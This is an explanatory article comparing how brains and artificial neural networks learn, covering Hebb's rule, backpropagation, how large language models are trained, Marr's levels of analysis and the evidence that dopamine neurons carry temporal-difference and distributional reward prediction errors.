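# Brains and machine learning: how far the analogy holds, and which designs AI builders copy

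## What is compared when an AI is said to learn like a brain?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program acquires an ability by adjusting itself to data, whereas older methods relied on rules that programmers wrote by hand. Its best-known products, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on artificial neural networks, which are large sets of simple numerical units with adjustable connections between them. Early researchers modelled these units loosely on nerve cells, and people still compare the networks to brains partly because of the name. People who say that such a system learns like a brain can mean only that experience changes its connections, that it corrects its mistakes by the same procedure as a brain, or that builders should copy the brain more closely than they do now.

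### Neurons, synapses and Hebb's rule

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. It receives input through fine branches called dendrites, and when the combined input is strong enough it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre towards other cells. One neuron affects another through a junction called a synapse. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The strength of this effect varies widely between synapses, and much of what a brain learns seems to lie in changes to those strengths. Neuroscientists call lasting changes of this kind plasticity.

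The classic account of when a synapse changes comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that if one neuron repeatedly helps make another fire, its connection to that neuron becomes more effective. The slogan "cells that fire together wire together" is a later paraphrase. *The calcitron*, a paper about a simplified model neuron, gives the rule in its simplest form, in which the inputs active when the receiving neuron spikes grow stronger and nothing else changes.

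Physiologists later found a process of this sort in living animals. After they stimulated fibres leading into the hippocampus, a region important for memory, the synapses there stayed stronger, an effect called long-term potentiation. According to *Genetic Mechanisms of Experience-Dependent Neuronal Plasticity*, a major cause is the movement of receptors (molecules that respond to the chemical signal) into and out of the receiving cell's membrane. Biologists also know how a synapse can register that two cells were active together. *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity* describes the role of another molecule, the NMDA receptor. Voltage changes in the receiving cell unblock this receptor, which then lets in calcium. The leading hypothesis is that a large surge of calcium strengthens the synapse, while a moderate, prolonged rise weakens it.

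But Hebb's rule is a simplification, and the brain has more than one learning rule to compare with a machine's. *The diversity of the plasticitome* (Chou, Dudek and colleagues, 2026) describes synaptic plasticity as a set of rules that differ with the type of synapse, the identity of the cells, the animal's stage of development and the chemical state of the tissue. In one experiment it summarises, the same pattern of paired activity strengthened connections between pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, but weakened their connections to basket cells, which inhibit neighbouring cells.

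### Weights, loss and backpropagation

An artificial unit is much simpler than a neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, an adjustable number that sets the strength of that connection. It then adds up the results, plus another adjustable number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. In a deep network, the outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. The weights usually start out random, so at first the network computes nothing useful.

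Training needs a score for how wrong the output is, called the loss or cost. Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. Each step calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight were increased slightly, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation is the procedure that calculates those slopes.

A network with two weights, and no biases or fixed function, is enough to show the problem. The input is 2 and the first weight, w₁, is 0.5, so the middle unit has the value 0.5 × 2 = 1. The second weight, w₂, is 3, so the output is 3 × 1 = 3. If the correct answer is 5 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is (3 − 5)² = 4. The problem is how to change w₁ to reduce that loss.

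The crudest solution is trial and error, which means nudging one weight, running the network again, and checking whether the loss has fallen. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) describes this method by its informal name, the "twiddle" algorithm. Raising w₁ by 0.001, to 0.501, gives an output of 3.006 and lowers the loss by 0.024, to about 3.976, so the slope is roughly −24.

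Backpropagation reaches the same slope by calculation, starting from the output and working back:

- The loss changes with the output at a rate of 2 × (3 − 5) = −4.
- The output changes with the middle unit at a rate of w₂, which is 3, so the loss changes with the middle unit at a rate of −4 × 3 = −12.
- The middle unit changes with w₁ at a rate equal to the input, 2, so the loss changes with w₁ at a rate of −12 × 2 = −24.

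A negative slope means w₁ should go up. With a step size of 0.01, w₁ moves from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.01 × 24 = 0.74. The output becomes 4.44 and the loss falls from 4 to about 0.31. In practice, the second weight moves in the same step.

Changing each weight slightly to see how the error changes requires a separate trial run for every weight, which is impractical when a network has hundreds of billions of them. Backpropagation calculates how sensitive the error is to every weight in one forward pass and one backward pass. This solves the credit assignment problem, which is to find which connections were responsible for an outcome.

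The same small network shows how much this differs from Hebb's rule. If the correct answer had been 1, the output of 3 would have been too high, the slope would have been +24, and gradient descent would have lowered w₁. Hebb's rule would strengthen w₁ in both cases, because the units on either side of it were active together and the rule has no term for error. Backpropagation also used the value of w₂ to correct w₁. The long dispute over whether brains could use anything similar centers on whether a synapse could get that kind of information about connections elsewhere.

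The gap is narrower than this suggests, because some versions of Hebb's rule lower a loss without any explicit error. Marblestone and colleagues note that certain forms find the directions in which the inputs vary most, which minimises the error in reconstructing those inputs. But they judge that local rules of this kind cannot account for how powerfully brains learn.

### How developers make a large language model

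A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and complete tasks. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Modern LLMs use a design called the transformer, in which each token's internal representation takes in information from the tokens before it. The representation of "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sporting equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier.

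The first stage, pretraining, supplies most of the model's knowledge. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The lower the probability it gave the token that actually came next, the larger its loss. Backpropagation and gradient descent then adjust the weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually complete record of the process. The team's largest model, with about 379 billion weights, trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. Machine-generated text now makes up a good part of such material, and the team produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of it for the model family. The largest model then trained with the same objective on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, while the team increased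 the amount of text it could take in at once to 512,000 tokens.

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which is different from helping a user. Developers therefore train it on examples of instructions and good responses, and then on human feedback. Keller and Eisenmann explain that human raters label the model's outputs by how well they match the behaviour developers want, and that further training makes the preferred kind of response more likely. The practice continues, and in its 2026 system card for the model Claude Opus 5, the AI company Anthropic lists preference selection among the jobs it gives to paid workers.

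A third kind of training is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from reward and penalty which actions to take. Here it is used on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a mathematics or coding problem many times, the program gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. The K2 team trained five specialist models this way for its largest model, in areas such as search, tool use and scientific reasoning. It then merged their weights into one model and finished by training it on demonstrations.

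Reinforcement learning of this sort depends on starting with a model that already knows a great deal. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models for producing one film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, after 40 steps without progress. A smaller model that began at about 0.5% never learned. The difference in size makes that comparison harder to interpret, but the team also changed the starting probability directly. Models that it had first trained on the quotation learned quickly, and models in which it had suppressed the quotation failed, because they never produced it and so never earned a reward. Partial credit for near misses could overcome this obstacle. An animal learning from reward faces the same difficulty, usually without a checker. *Scaling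 works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 news feature in Transformer, points out that animals cope with open-ended situations in which it is hard to tell which action deserves a reward.

Developers normally fix a model's weights once training ends. Claude Opus 5, for instance, has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026. A conversation changes the model's input but not its weights, so whatever the model picks up from a user is lost when that text is gone, unless an outside system stores it. Developers do train new versions, but learning and use are separate phases, whereas in a brain they overlap for life.

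### Three levels at which two systems can match

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information: what problem it solves and why that one, what algorithm it uses and on what representation of the input, and what physical mechanism carries out the algorithm.

His example was a supermarket cash register. The problem it solves is addition, because shoppers expect the total to be the same whatever the order of the goods, and expect to pay nothing if they buy an item and return it. The algorithm is to add the rightmost digits first and carry. The mechanism is a set of wires and transistors. A child who adds two numbers on paper may solve the same problem by the same algorithm, but with a different mechanism. Another child might get the answer by counting up one at a time. The two children solve the same problem with the same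 kind of physical mechanism, but they use different algorithms.

For this comparison, a part of a brain and a part of a machine are analogues if they match at one of these levels, and a claim that they match is incomplete unless the level is specified. Marr used the levels to answer a popular objection in his day, that brains work in parallel and computers serially. He replied that this is a difference of algorithm, which gives no reason to think that a computer could not do the same tasks. But he accepted that mechanism influences algorithm. Biological wiring can grow in three dimensions, so a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, and this favours parallel methods.

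The physical level is the least clearly defined of the three. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, argues that this level lumps together a system's internal causal structure, an organism's biological functions and the organism's interactions with its surroundings. These interactions matter a good deal for learning because an animal's actions help determine what it experiences next.

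For an LLM during pretraining, the levels are easy to fill in. The goal is to predict the next token, the algorithm is gradient descent with backpropagation, and the hardware is computer chips. Yet Keller and Eisenmann observe that nobody has been able to predict everything the trained models can do, even with complete knowledge of the hardware, the code and the objective. "Algorithm" can mean either the procedure that adjusts the weights, which engineers wrote, or the method the finished network uses to answer a question, which nobody wrote and researchers have to discover. A claim that AI learns like a brain is about the weight-adjusting procedure, so evidence that a trained model answers like a person does not settle it.

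### A test for a meaningful analogue

Any two learning systems resemble each other somehow, so a resemblance alone means little. An analogy is more useful if it lets us predict something about one system from the other that could turn out false. "Both change their connections with experience" fails this test because almost no observation could count against it. "The brain minimises a loss" is nearly as weak on its own. Marblestone and colleagues, who defend a version of it, concede that many processes can be seen as optimisation, including the motion of bodies under the laws of physics. They therefore make two narrower claims, that the brain has mechanisms for assigning credit through many layers of neurons and that it has machinery specifying which losses each network should reduce. Experiments could show either claim to be wrong.

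The most common analogy, between an artificial unit and a neuron, is weak if it means that the two run the same algorithm. If they did, one unit should reproduce what one neuron does with its inputs. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) cites modelling work in which an artificial network needed five to eight hidden layers to imitate a single pyramidal neuron. When the modellers removed the effects of NMDA receptors, one layer was enough. The mismatch therefore comes from the dendrites, which do computations of their own before anything reaches the cell body.

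A theory of the brain can fail at one level without failing at another. In 1976, Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio published an algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes to judge depth. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use that algorithm, so they replaced it with another in 1979, but they kept the same account of the problem.

Findings about people can also be used to predict how machines behave. Psychologists had found that when people repeatedly judge the probability of the same event, their answers vary most for middling probabilities and least near the extremes. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, report that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, shows the same pattern, and that its judgements about related events break the rules of probability in similar ways to people's. GPT-4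 might not have shown the pattern, so the result is real evidence that it behaves like people in this respect. The likeness may not extend to the underlying process, because GPT-4 learned from text that people wrote and could have picked up these patterns without sharing the process that produces them in people.

Good predictions about an LLM can also come from its training objective alone, without reference to the brain, as in other work that Ku and colleagues describe. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where frequency shouldn't matter. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in writing.

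### Four parts of a learning system

Comparing brains with AI systems part by part helps avoid vague answers. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind researcher who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, divides a learning system into its architecture (what its parts are and how they connect), its learning rule (how the connections change) and its training signals (what the changes are meant to improve, such as a loss or a reward). Data is a useful fourth part, because the same network with the same rule and signal learns different things from different data. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a paper on modelling altered states of consciousness, lists the same four as the dimensions along which researchers vary neural networks when they use them as theories of the brain. Marblestone sometimes adds the starting values of the weights, which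 can be grouped here with architecture because both describe the system before it has learned anything.

| Part | In a current LLM | In a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A transformer with random starting weights | Many cell types and regions, with partly inborn wiring |
| Learning rule | Gradient descent with backpropagation, during training only | Many forms of plasticity, active throughout life |
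| Training signals | Next-token error, human preferences, verdicts from checkers | Reward and, on Marblestone's account, many inborn signals that differ by region and age |
| Data | Trillions of tokens that developers select, mostly text | A stream of sensation that depends partly on the animal's own actions |

The many differences in architecture bear less directly on the claim that the two systems learn alike. The transformer's design draws little from the brain, so its differences from cortex are unsurprising. The main differences are in the other three parts. The AI's learning rule may have no close counterpart in the brain, its training signals are few and simple compared with the brain's, and its data is different in kind and far greater in quantity.

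Marblestone would put training signals first. He thinks AI research has largely mastered architectures and learning rules but neglected the question of what a system should learn to improve. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that machine learning favours mathematically simple loss functions, while evolution may have built many specific ones that switch on at different stages of development. His 2016 paper with Wayne and Kording sketches how this could work for faces. A brain region might first learn to detect faces using a crude inborn cue, such as two dots above a line, and later learn to tell expressions apart using signals from areas that handle social reward.

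He calls this a hunch and acknowledges that the parts are hard to rank because the open questions about them are entangled. A child might need fewer examples than a machine because inborn signals direct attention to the right things, because the brain has a better learning rule, or because its wiring already encodes facts about the world. The fact that people learn from fewer examples therefore doesn't show which part is responsible. To find out, researchers have to examine the parts one at a time. The training signal they know best in the brain is the one that dopamine neurons carry.

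## Is dopamine the brain's version of a reinforcement-learning error?

Dopamine is a neuromodulator, a chemical that changes the way many neurons respond and learn. Most of the neurons that send it to the forebrain lie in two neighbouring regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Many of them fire according to the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it had learned to expect. A machine-learning algorithm from the 1980s calculates much the same quantity, and this is the best-supported parallel between a brain and a learning machine. The original theory that dopamine signals this difference was too simple, because dopamine neurons vary more than it allowed and some dopamine signals concern things other than reward. A minority of researchers think the theory is wrong.

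### Temporal-difference learning

If food regularly follows a light, a rat learns that the light predicts food. If an experimenter then adds a sound to the light and gives the same food, the rat learns little or nothing about the sound. Psychologists call this blocking. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) gives the usual explanation that the light already predicts the food fully, so there is no error left to learn from.

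A learner that wants to predict all its future reward has a practical difficulty, because it would have to wait for every reward to arrive before it could check the prediction. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed partly from data on animal behaviour, avoids the wait by comparing each prediction with the next one. The error is:

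δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the learner's current situation, or state, and s′ is the next state. V(s) is the learner's estimate of the total reward still to come from s, and V(s′) is the same estimate for s′. The reward that arrives between the two states is r. The discount factor, γ, is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The error, δ, is positive when things turn out better than V(s) implied and negative when they turn out worse. The learner then adds a fraction of the error to V(s), and that fraction is the learning rate.

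Suppose a cue comes before a reward of 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and γ is 1, so delayed rewards are not discounted. The cue's value starts at 0. The trial ends with the reward, so V(s′) is 0 when the reward arrives. On the first trial, the error at that moment is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the cue's value rises by half of that, to 0.5. The error is 0.5 on the second trial and 0.25 on the third, which brings the cue's value to 0.875. If the experimenter withholds the reward on the fourth trial, the error is 0 + 0 − 0.875 = −0.875.

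An error also occurs when the cue appears. If cues come at unpredictable times, the predicted value just before a cue is about 0, so the jump to the cue's value is a positive error.

| Trial | Error when the cue appears | Error when the reward is due | Cue's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 (no reward) | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

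With training, the positive error moves from the reward to the cue that predicts it, and a missing reward produces a negative error at the time it was due.

### The recordings in monkeys

Wolfram Schultz's laboratory had found this pattern in single dopamine neurons of awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then received a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the burst came at the light, and the juice no longer had any effect. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped well below its normal rate when the juice would have come.

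That fall in firing is the most telling result, because nothing happens to the monkey at that moment, and a neuron that responded only to pleasant events would not change its firing. Timing also mattered. In later experiments that Schultz and colleagues mention, juice that came half a second early or late produced a burst again. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in the same general way, whether the reward was juice or a piece of apple. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not produce these bursts.

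Recordings show that a signal accompanies learning, but not that it causes learning. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested for causation in *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning*. In the blocking procedure they used, rats normally fail to learn about a second cue when the first already predicts the reward. Using optogenetics, which involves genetically modifying neurons so that light can switch them on or off, the team activated the rats' dopamine neurons at the time of the reward. This supplied an artificial prediction error, and the rats learned about the second cue.

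Schultz and colleagues modeled the delay between light and juice by giving the light a separate adjustable weight for every time step that followed it. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how a brain tracks such intervals. They also doubted that a single broadcast error signal could be enough for learning. An animal that knows only that things went better than expected, and not which event was responsible, might learn to approach food when it is thirsty.

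### Neurons that make different predictions

In the TD rule, V(s) is the average of the rewards that might follow, which leaves out how much those rewards vary. A cue that brings one drop of juice half the time and nine drops the other half has the same value as a cue that always brings five.

AI researchers addressed this with distributional reinforcement learning, which keeps many predictions at once, some more optimistic than others. The only change to the TD rule is that each predictor has its own weights for positive and negative errors. If a cue brings a reward of 1 half the time and nothing otherwise, a predictor that learns equally fast from both kinds of error settles around 0.5. One that learns three times as fast from positive errors as from negative ones settles around 0.75, where the upward corrections (3 × 0.25) balance the downward ones (1 × 0.75). Together, the predictors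 describe the whole range of likely rewards.

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for the same arrangement in mice by reanalysing recordings from a Harvard laboratory. Most of the team worked at the AI company DeepMind, and distributional learning had already at least doubled the performance of some artificial systems. In one task, six mice received one of seven amounts of water, chosen at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. Receiving 5 microlitres significantly raised the firing of 13 of the 40 dopamine neurons and lowered that of 10 others. The neurons therefore differed in their reversal point, the amount at which a neuron's response changes from below its baseline to above it. The standard theory predicts the same reversal point for all of them.

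In another task, five mice smelled odours that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Of 31 neurons, 10 had responses to the 50% odour that were shifted significantly towards their responses to the 90% odour ("optimistic"), and 9 had responses shifted significantly towards those for the 10% odour ("pessimistic"). Noise alone would have produced about 3 such neurons in total.

Variety among neurons is weak evidence by itself, since biological parts vary for many reasons. The theory's more specific prediction is that neurons with high reversal points should respond more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones. Dabney and colleagues found that correlation and approximately reconstructed the distribution of rewards from the neurons' responses. Most of the mice had too few recorded neurons to analyse individually, but the main effects held in the mouse with the most. *Distributional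 reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* later reported similar diversity in single neurons of the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region, in primates.

This result meets the test of a useful analogue better than most because an AI technique led to a claim about neurons that could have turned out false, and the relevant data already existed. Earlier researchers had noticed the variability but mostly treated it as incidental or as measurement error.

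Dopamine neurons also differ in how steeply they discount future rewards. A predictor with a single discount factor, γ, can assign the same value to a small reward soon and a large one later. If γ is 0.5, a reward of 1 after one step is worth 0.5, and so is a reward of 4 after three steps. A second predictor with γ = 0.9 separates them, because it values the first at 0.9 and the second at about 2.9.

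Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, trained eight mice to associate four odours with water that came after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. Of the 50 dopamine neurons they analysed, some responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually as the delay grew. Because the neurons differed in this way, the team could use their responses to an odour to estimate when the water was due. The result may also explain why people and animals discount the future steeply at first and then more gently, whereas the TD rule removes the same fraction at each step. Single neurons fitted the TD pattern, but averaging many neurons with different discount factors produces the curve seen in behaviour.

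The same idea can explain why, as mice moved along a virtual corridor towards a reward, the activity of 53 out of 90 neurons ramped up and that of 32 ramped down. Suppose the value of the animal's position rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in one step, with no reward yet. A neuron with a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 has an error of 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.04, while a neuron with γ = 0.7 has an error of −0.08. For 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the discount factors that Masset and colleagues estimated in one task correlated with those from the other at 0.45. This moderate correlation suggests that the time horizon is partly a property of the cell. It also seems to depend on the cell's location. In rats, *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* found progressively shorter horizons from the lower to the upper, outer parts of the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex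 that helps select actions and receives much of the brain's dopamine.

*A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues, 2025) considers reward size and delay together, using data from 43 identified neurons in six mice. In her doctoral thesis, Sousa (2024) describes the underlying algorithm, which learns the joint distribution of future rewards over time and magnitude. Neurons that worked this way could together represent a large, probably distant reward separately from a small, probably near one. According to the Champalimaud Foundation (2025), the Lisbon institute where the team worked, the project began when Margarida Sousa heard a talk by Matthew Botvinick of the AI company Google DeepMind, one of Dabney's coauthors.

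Forty or fifty neurons from a handful of mice is a small sample for inferring a population code. It is also unclear how the brain would use such a code. Each optimistic neuron would need to update mainly its own optimistic prediction, and nobody has yet traced wiring that specific. Masset and colleagues found that a model with one shared value estimate fitted their corridor data about as well as a model with a separate estimate for each neuron.

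### Errors about actions and neutral events

These extensions all tie dopamine to reward. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports a dopamine signal that appears not to depend on it. Mice heard a burst of tones and had to go to a left or right port, depending on whether the tones were mostly high or low. In the lower front part of the striatum, dopamine followed reward errors as usual. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, it rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site.

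The team argues that this signal is an action prediction error, which is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly its situation predicted that action. Suppose a high sound predicts a left turn with a strength of 0.2. If the mouse then goes left, the error is 0.8. Once practice has raised the prediction to 0.9, the same turn produces an error of 0.1. Several findings are consistent with this explanation. The signal shrank as the mice learned, even after the team allowed for changes in how they moved. It grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced the usual sound before the same movement. A reward that was larger or smaller than expected did not significantly change the signal.

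Stimulation showed that the signal drives learning. When Greenstreet and colleagues triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made a choice, the mice gradually became more likely to make that choice. The stimulation didn't bias them towards it on the same trial, and they didn't prefer places where they received it. Stimulation at the time of the outcome didn't produce this gradual shift.

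A system that only repeats past actions cannot discover which actions are good. In the team's simulations, a learner with only action errors did no better than chance, one with only reward errors succeeded, and one with both succeeded faster. In this account, the learner uses reward errors to find the right response and action errors to make it a habit. The results in mice fitted this account: silencing the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, but began to have a consistent effect once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time. The interpretation is still uncertain, because neurons in the same region also release dopamine in response to threats, and the team does not know how the two signals fit together.

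The neuroscientist Kauê Costa has studied learning that involves neither reward nor action. Interviewed in *Learning from unexpected results* (Feltman, Pathak and Sugiura, 2026), he describes one large family of theories in which an animal fundamentally learns how good or bad an event is. Animals also learn other things, such as which sound usually follows another.

In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) exposed 14 rats to pairs of neutral cues, with no food involved. Cue A came before B, and C came before D. At first, all four cues produced a pulse of dopamine, and the pulses shrank with repetition, as they would if dopamine simply marked novelty. But the responses to B and D, which the rats could now predict, shrank faster and further. When the team reversed the order for another five rats, the responses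 to B and D returned at once. For six others, the team swapped the second cues, so that D followed A and B followed C. The responses to B and D rose again, although both cues were familiar and still came second.

Neither novelty alone nor a general expectation that some cue is coming explains these changes. Costa and colleagues call the signal a sensory prediction error. It appeared at sites that also showed ordinary reward errors when the rats later learned that B brought food. After B had become a signal for food, normal rats responded more to A than to C, so they had inferred that A would lead to B and then food. Yet their dopamine responses to A and C did not differ, which the team had not expected. The study therefore gives better support for dopamine's role in learning which events go together than for its role in using that knowledge.

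### A rival account, from rewards back to causes

A more radical challenge is that dopamine does not carry a reward prediction error at all. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that when something important happens, an animal learns what tended to come before it, then converts that knowledge into a prediction.

The two directions can give very different numbers. Suppose a tone sounds 100 times, food follows 10 of those tones, and food never comes without a tone before it. The forward probability, that food follows a tone, is 10%, while the backward probability, that a tone came before food, is 100%. An animal that also knows how common tones and food are can calculate the first figure from the second by Bayes' rule, as 1 × 10/100 = 0.1. The backward method takes less work because the animal needs to search for causes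 only after the few events that matter, and can ignore the many cues that aren't followed by one. On this account, dopamine marks an event as one whose causes are worth learning.

The two theories often predict the same thing, so Jeong and colleagues looked for situations in which the predictions differ. They measured dopamine release in mice, in the nucleus accumbens, part of the lower striatum. In one test, mice received drops of sugar solution at random times with no cue. If dopamine signals a reward error, the response should stay the same or shrink as a mouse comes to expect sugar in that place, but it grew. In another test, two cues came in sequence before a reward. TD learning in its simplest form passes value back one step at a time, so the dopamine response should appear at the later cue and then move to the earlier one. The team did not find that movement.

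Defenders of TD learning have replied with data and better models. *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses mirrors the progression of temporal difference error in machine learning* (Amo, Matias and colleagues, 2022) reported that the dopamine response did move gradually backward in time as mice learned. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025), mice received extra rewards between trials, which made a cue less informative. Dopamine responses to the cue fell when the extra rewards came without warning, but fell much less when another cue preceded them. A TD model reproduced this result if it treated the time between trials as a state with its own value, but the backward-looking model did not. A TD learner could also show a growing response to the random sugar drops if some faint sound or smell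 of the delivery became a cue for the taste.

These replies are good enough to keep the TD account ahead, but the TD rule does not specify what counts as a state. A modeller who chooses the states after seeing the data can therefore fit many results. The backward-looking theory has been useful if only because it has forced supporters of the TD account to commit to particular states and test them.

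*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* proposes that dopamine sets how fast an animal changes its behaviour, rather than conveying the error itself. Mice with larger initial dopamine responses to reward developed learned behaviour differently, but the size of those responses did not correlate with how a cue acquired value. Manipulating dopamine within its natural range had several effects predicted by the paper's model but not by value learning.

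Some of the best evidence for TD learning now comes from the circuit, where the argument about states matters less. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports experiments in which researchers stimulated neurons in the nucleus accumbens that influence the dopamine cells. Steady stimulation mimics a constant value, V. With no reward and γ = 0.9, the TD error is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 if V stays at 1, and −0.2 if V stays at 2. As the rule predicts, the dopamine response settled below its baseline, and lower when the stimulation was faster. This is good evidence that the circuit can do the subtraction in the TD rule. It doesn't show whether animals then learn from the result as the rule prescribes, which depends on how dopamine gates changes in synapses.

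### Wanting and liking

Neither the TD theory nor its rivals require dopamine to produce pleasure, though people often describe it as a pleasure chemical. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent decades separating pleasure, which he calls "liking", from the motivation to get something, which he calls "wanting". He measures liking in rats by their facial reactions. Like human infants, rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

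Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in their striatum. Such rats do not seek food and will starve unless fed, yet they reacted to sugar with the same signs of pleasure as normal rats and could still learn to dislike a taste after it had made them ill. Other work from Berridge's laboratory links liking to small areas in the nucleus accumbens and elsewhere that respond to the brain's own opioids. Berridge argues that dopamine makes cues trigger wanting, which can grow without any increase in pleasure, and he and Robinson explain addiction this way.

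The theory conflicts with the TD account when a cue's attraction changes without new learning. In *Instant transformation of learned repulsion into motivational "wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that a lever signalled a squirt of unpleasantly salty water, and the rats learned to avoid it. They then used drugs to induce a severe salt deficiency, which the rats had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached it eagerly, before they had tasted the salt in their new state. A TD learner that relies on stored values could not do this, because V for the lever would stay negative until a new experience corrected it. The rats must have combined what they knew about the lever with their present need.

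*Putting desire on a budget* describes two views of dopamine. In the learning view, dopamine changes connections between neurons after a reward. In the motivational view, it affects how strongly an animal acts on values it has already learned. The two views are compatible if dopamine does both jobs, and the paper fits both within a temporal-difference (TD) framework. A weight update in an artificial network does only the first job, changing what the system will do later but not how vigorously it acts now.

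### Reward in language models, and the level of the match

Dopamine and TD learning match well at two of Marr's levels, the problem being solved and the algorithm. Both predict future reward from present cues, and many dopamine neurons seem to carry the quantity that the TD algorithm uses to do so. The match in algorithm is partial, because a brain also learns from errors about actions and neutral events, and because stored values cannot explain why the rats suddenly wanted salt. The physical mechanisms do not match, since one is a pulse of dopamine and the other is a number in a computer's memory.

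This conclusion does not carry over to LLMs. On mathematics and coding tasks, the checking program's 1 or 0 is often the only score for a whole answer. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used algorithm for learning from such scores. It compares each score with the average across all the model's attempts at the same question. If two attempts out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers get 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. The algorithm then divides these figures by the standard deviation of the scores, about 0.43, to get about 1.7 and −0.6.

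This is a reward prediction error in a broad sense, since it is the reward minus a measure of what the model usually achieves. But it is not a temporal-difference error, because the method compares finished answers rather than predictions from one moment to the next. Every token in an answer receives the same figure, so when a 2,000-token answer is correct, training reinforces a useless detour as much as the step that solved the problem. A monkey's dopamine neurons, by contrast, respond separately to the light and to the missing juice a second or so later.

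The contrast depends on the training method. Some developers use a second network to estimate the value of an unfinished answer, then calculate TD errors as the text grows. OpenAI did this in 2022 when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on human preferences. That algorithm is closer to the dopamine system's. Shao and colleagues dropped the second network largely because it took a lot of computing power to run and was hard to train accurately when only the last token receives a score.

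Most of an LLM's knowledge comes from pretraining, where the error at every token specifies which token should have come. Costa's sensory errors are the nearest thing to this in the dopamine system, because they also concern what comes next and need no reward. The prediction problem is the same, but the algorithm probably differs, because a rise in dopamine can show that a rat heard the wrong sound without specifying which sound it should have heard, and a network needs that information to correct its prediction.

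## What do the brain's other chemical signals do for learning?

The brain can learn from a prediction error only if the error leads to changes at the right synapses, and the best size for those changes depends on the circumstances. Four neuromodulators help determine which synapses change and by how much: dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline (also called norepinephrine) and acetylcholine. There is good evidence that these chemicals control whether a recently active synapse changes. The evidence only partly supports a tidier theory, in which each chemical sets one number in a learning algorithm.

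### How neuromodulators differ from ordinary transmission

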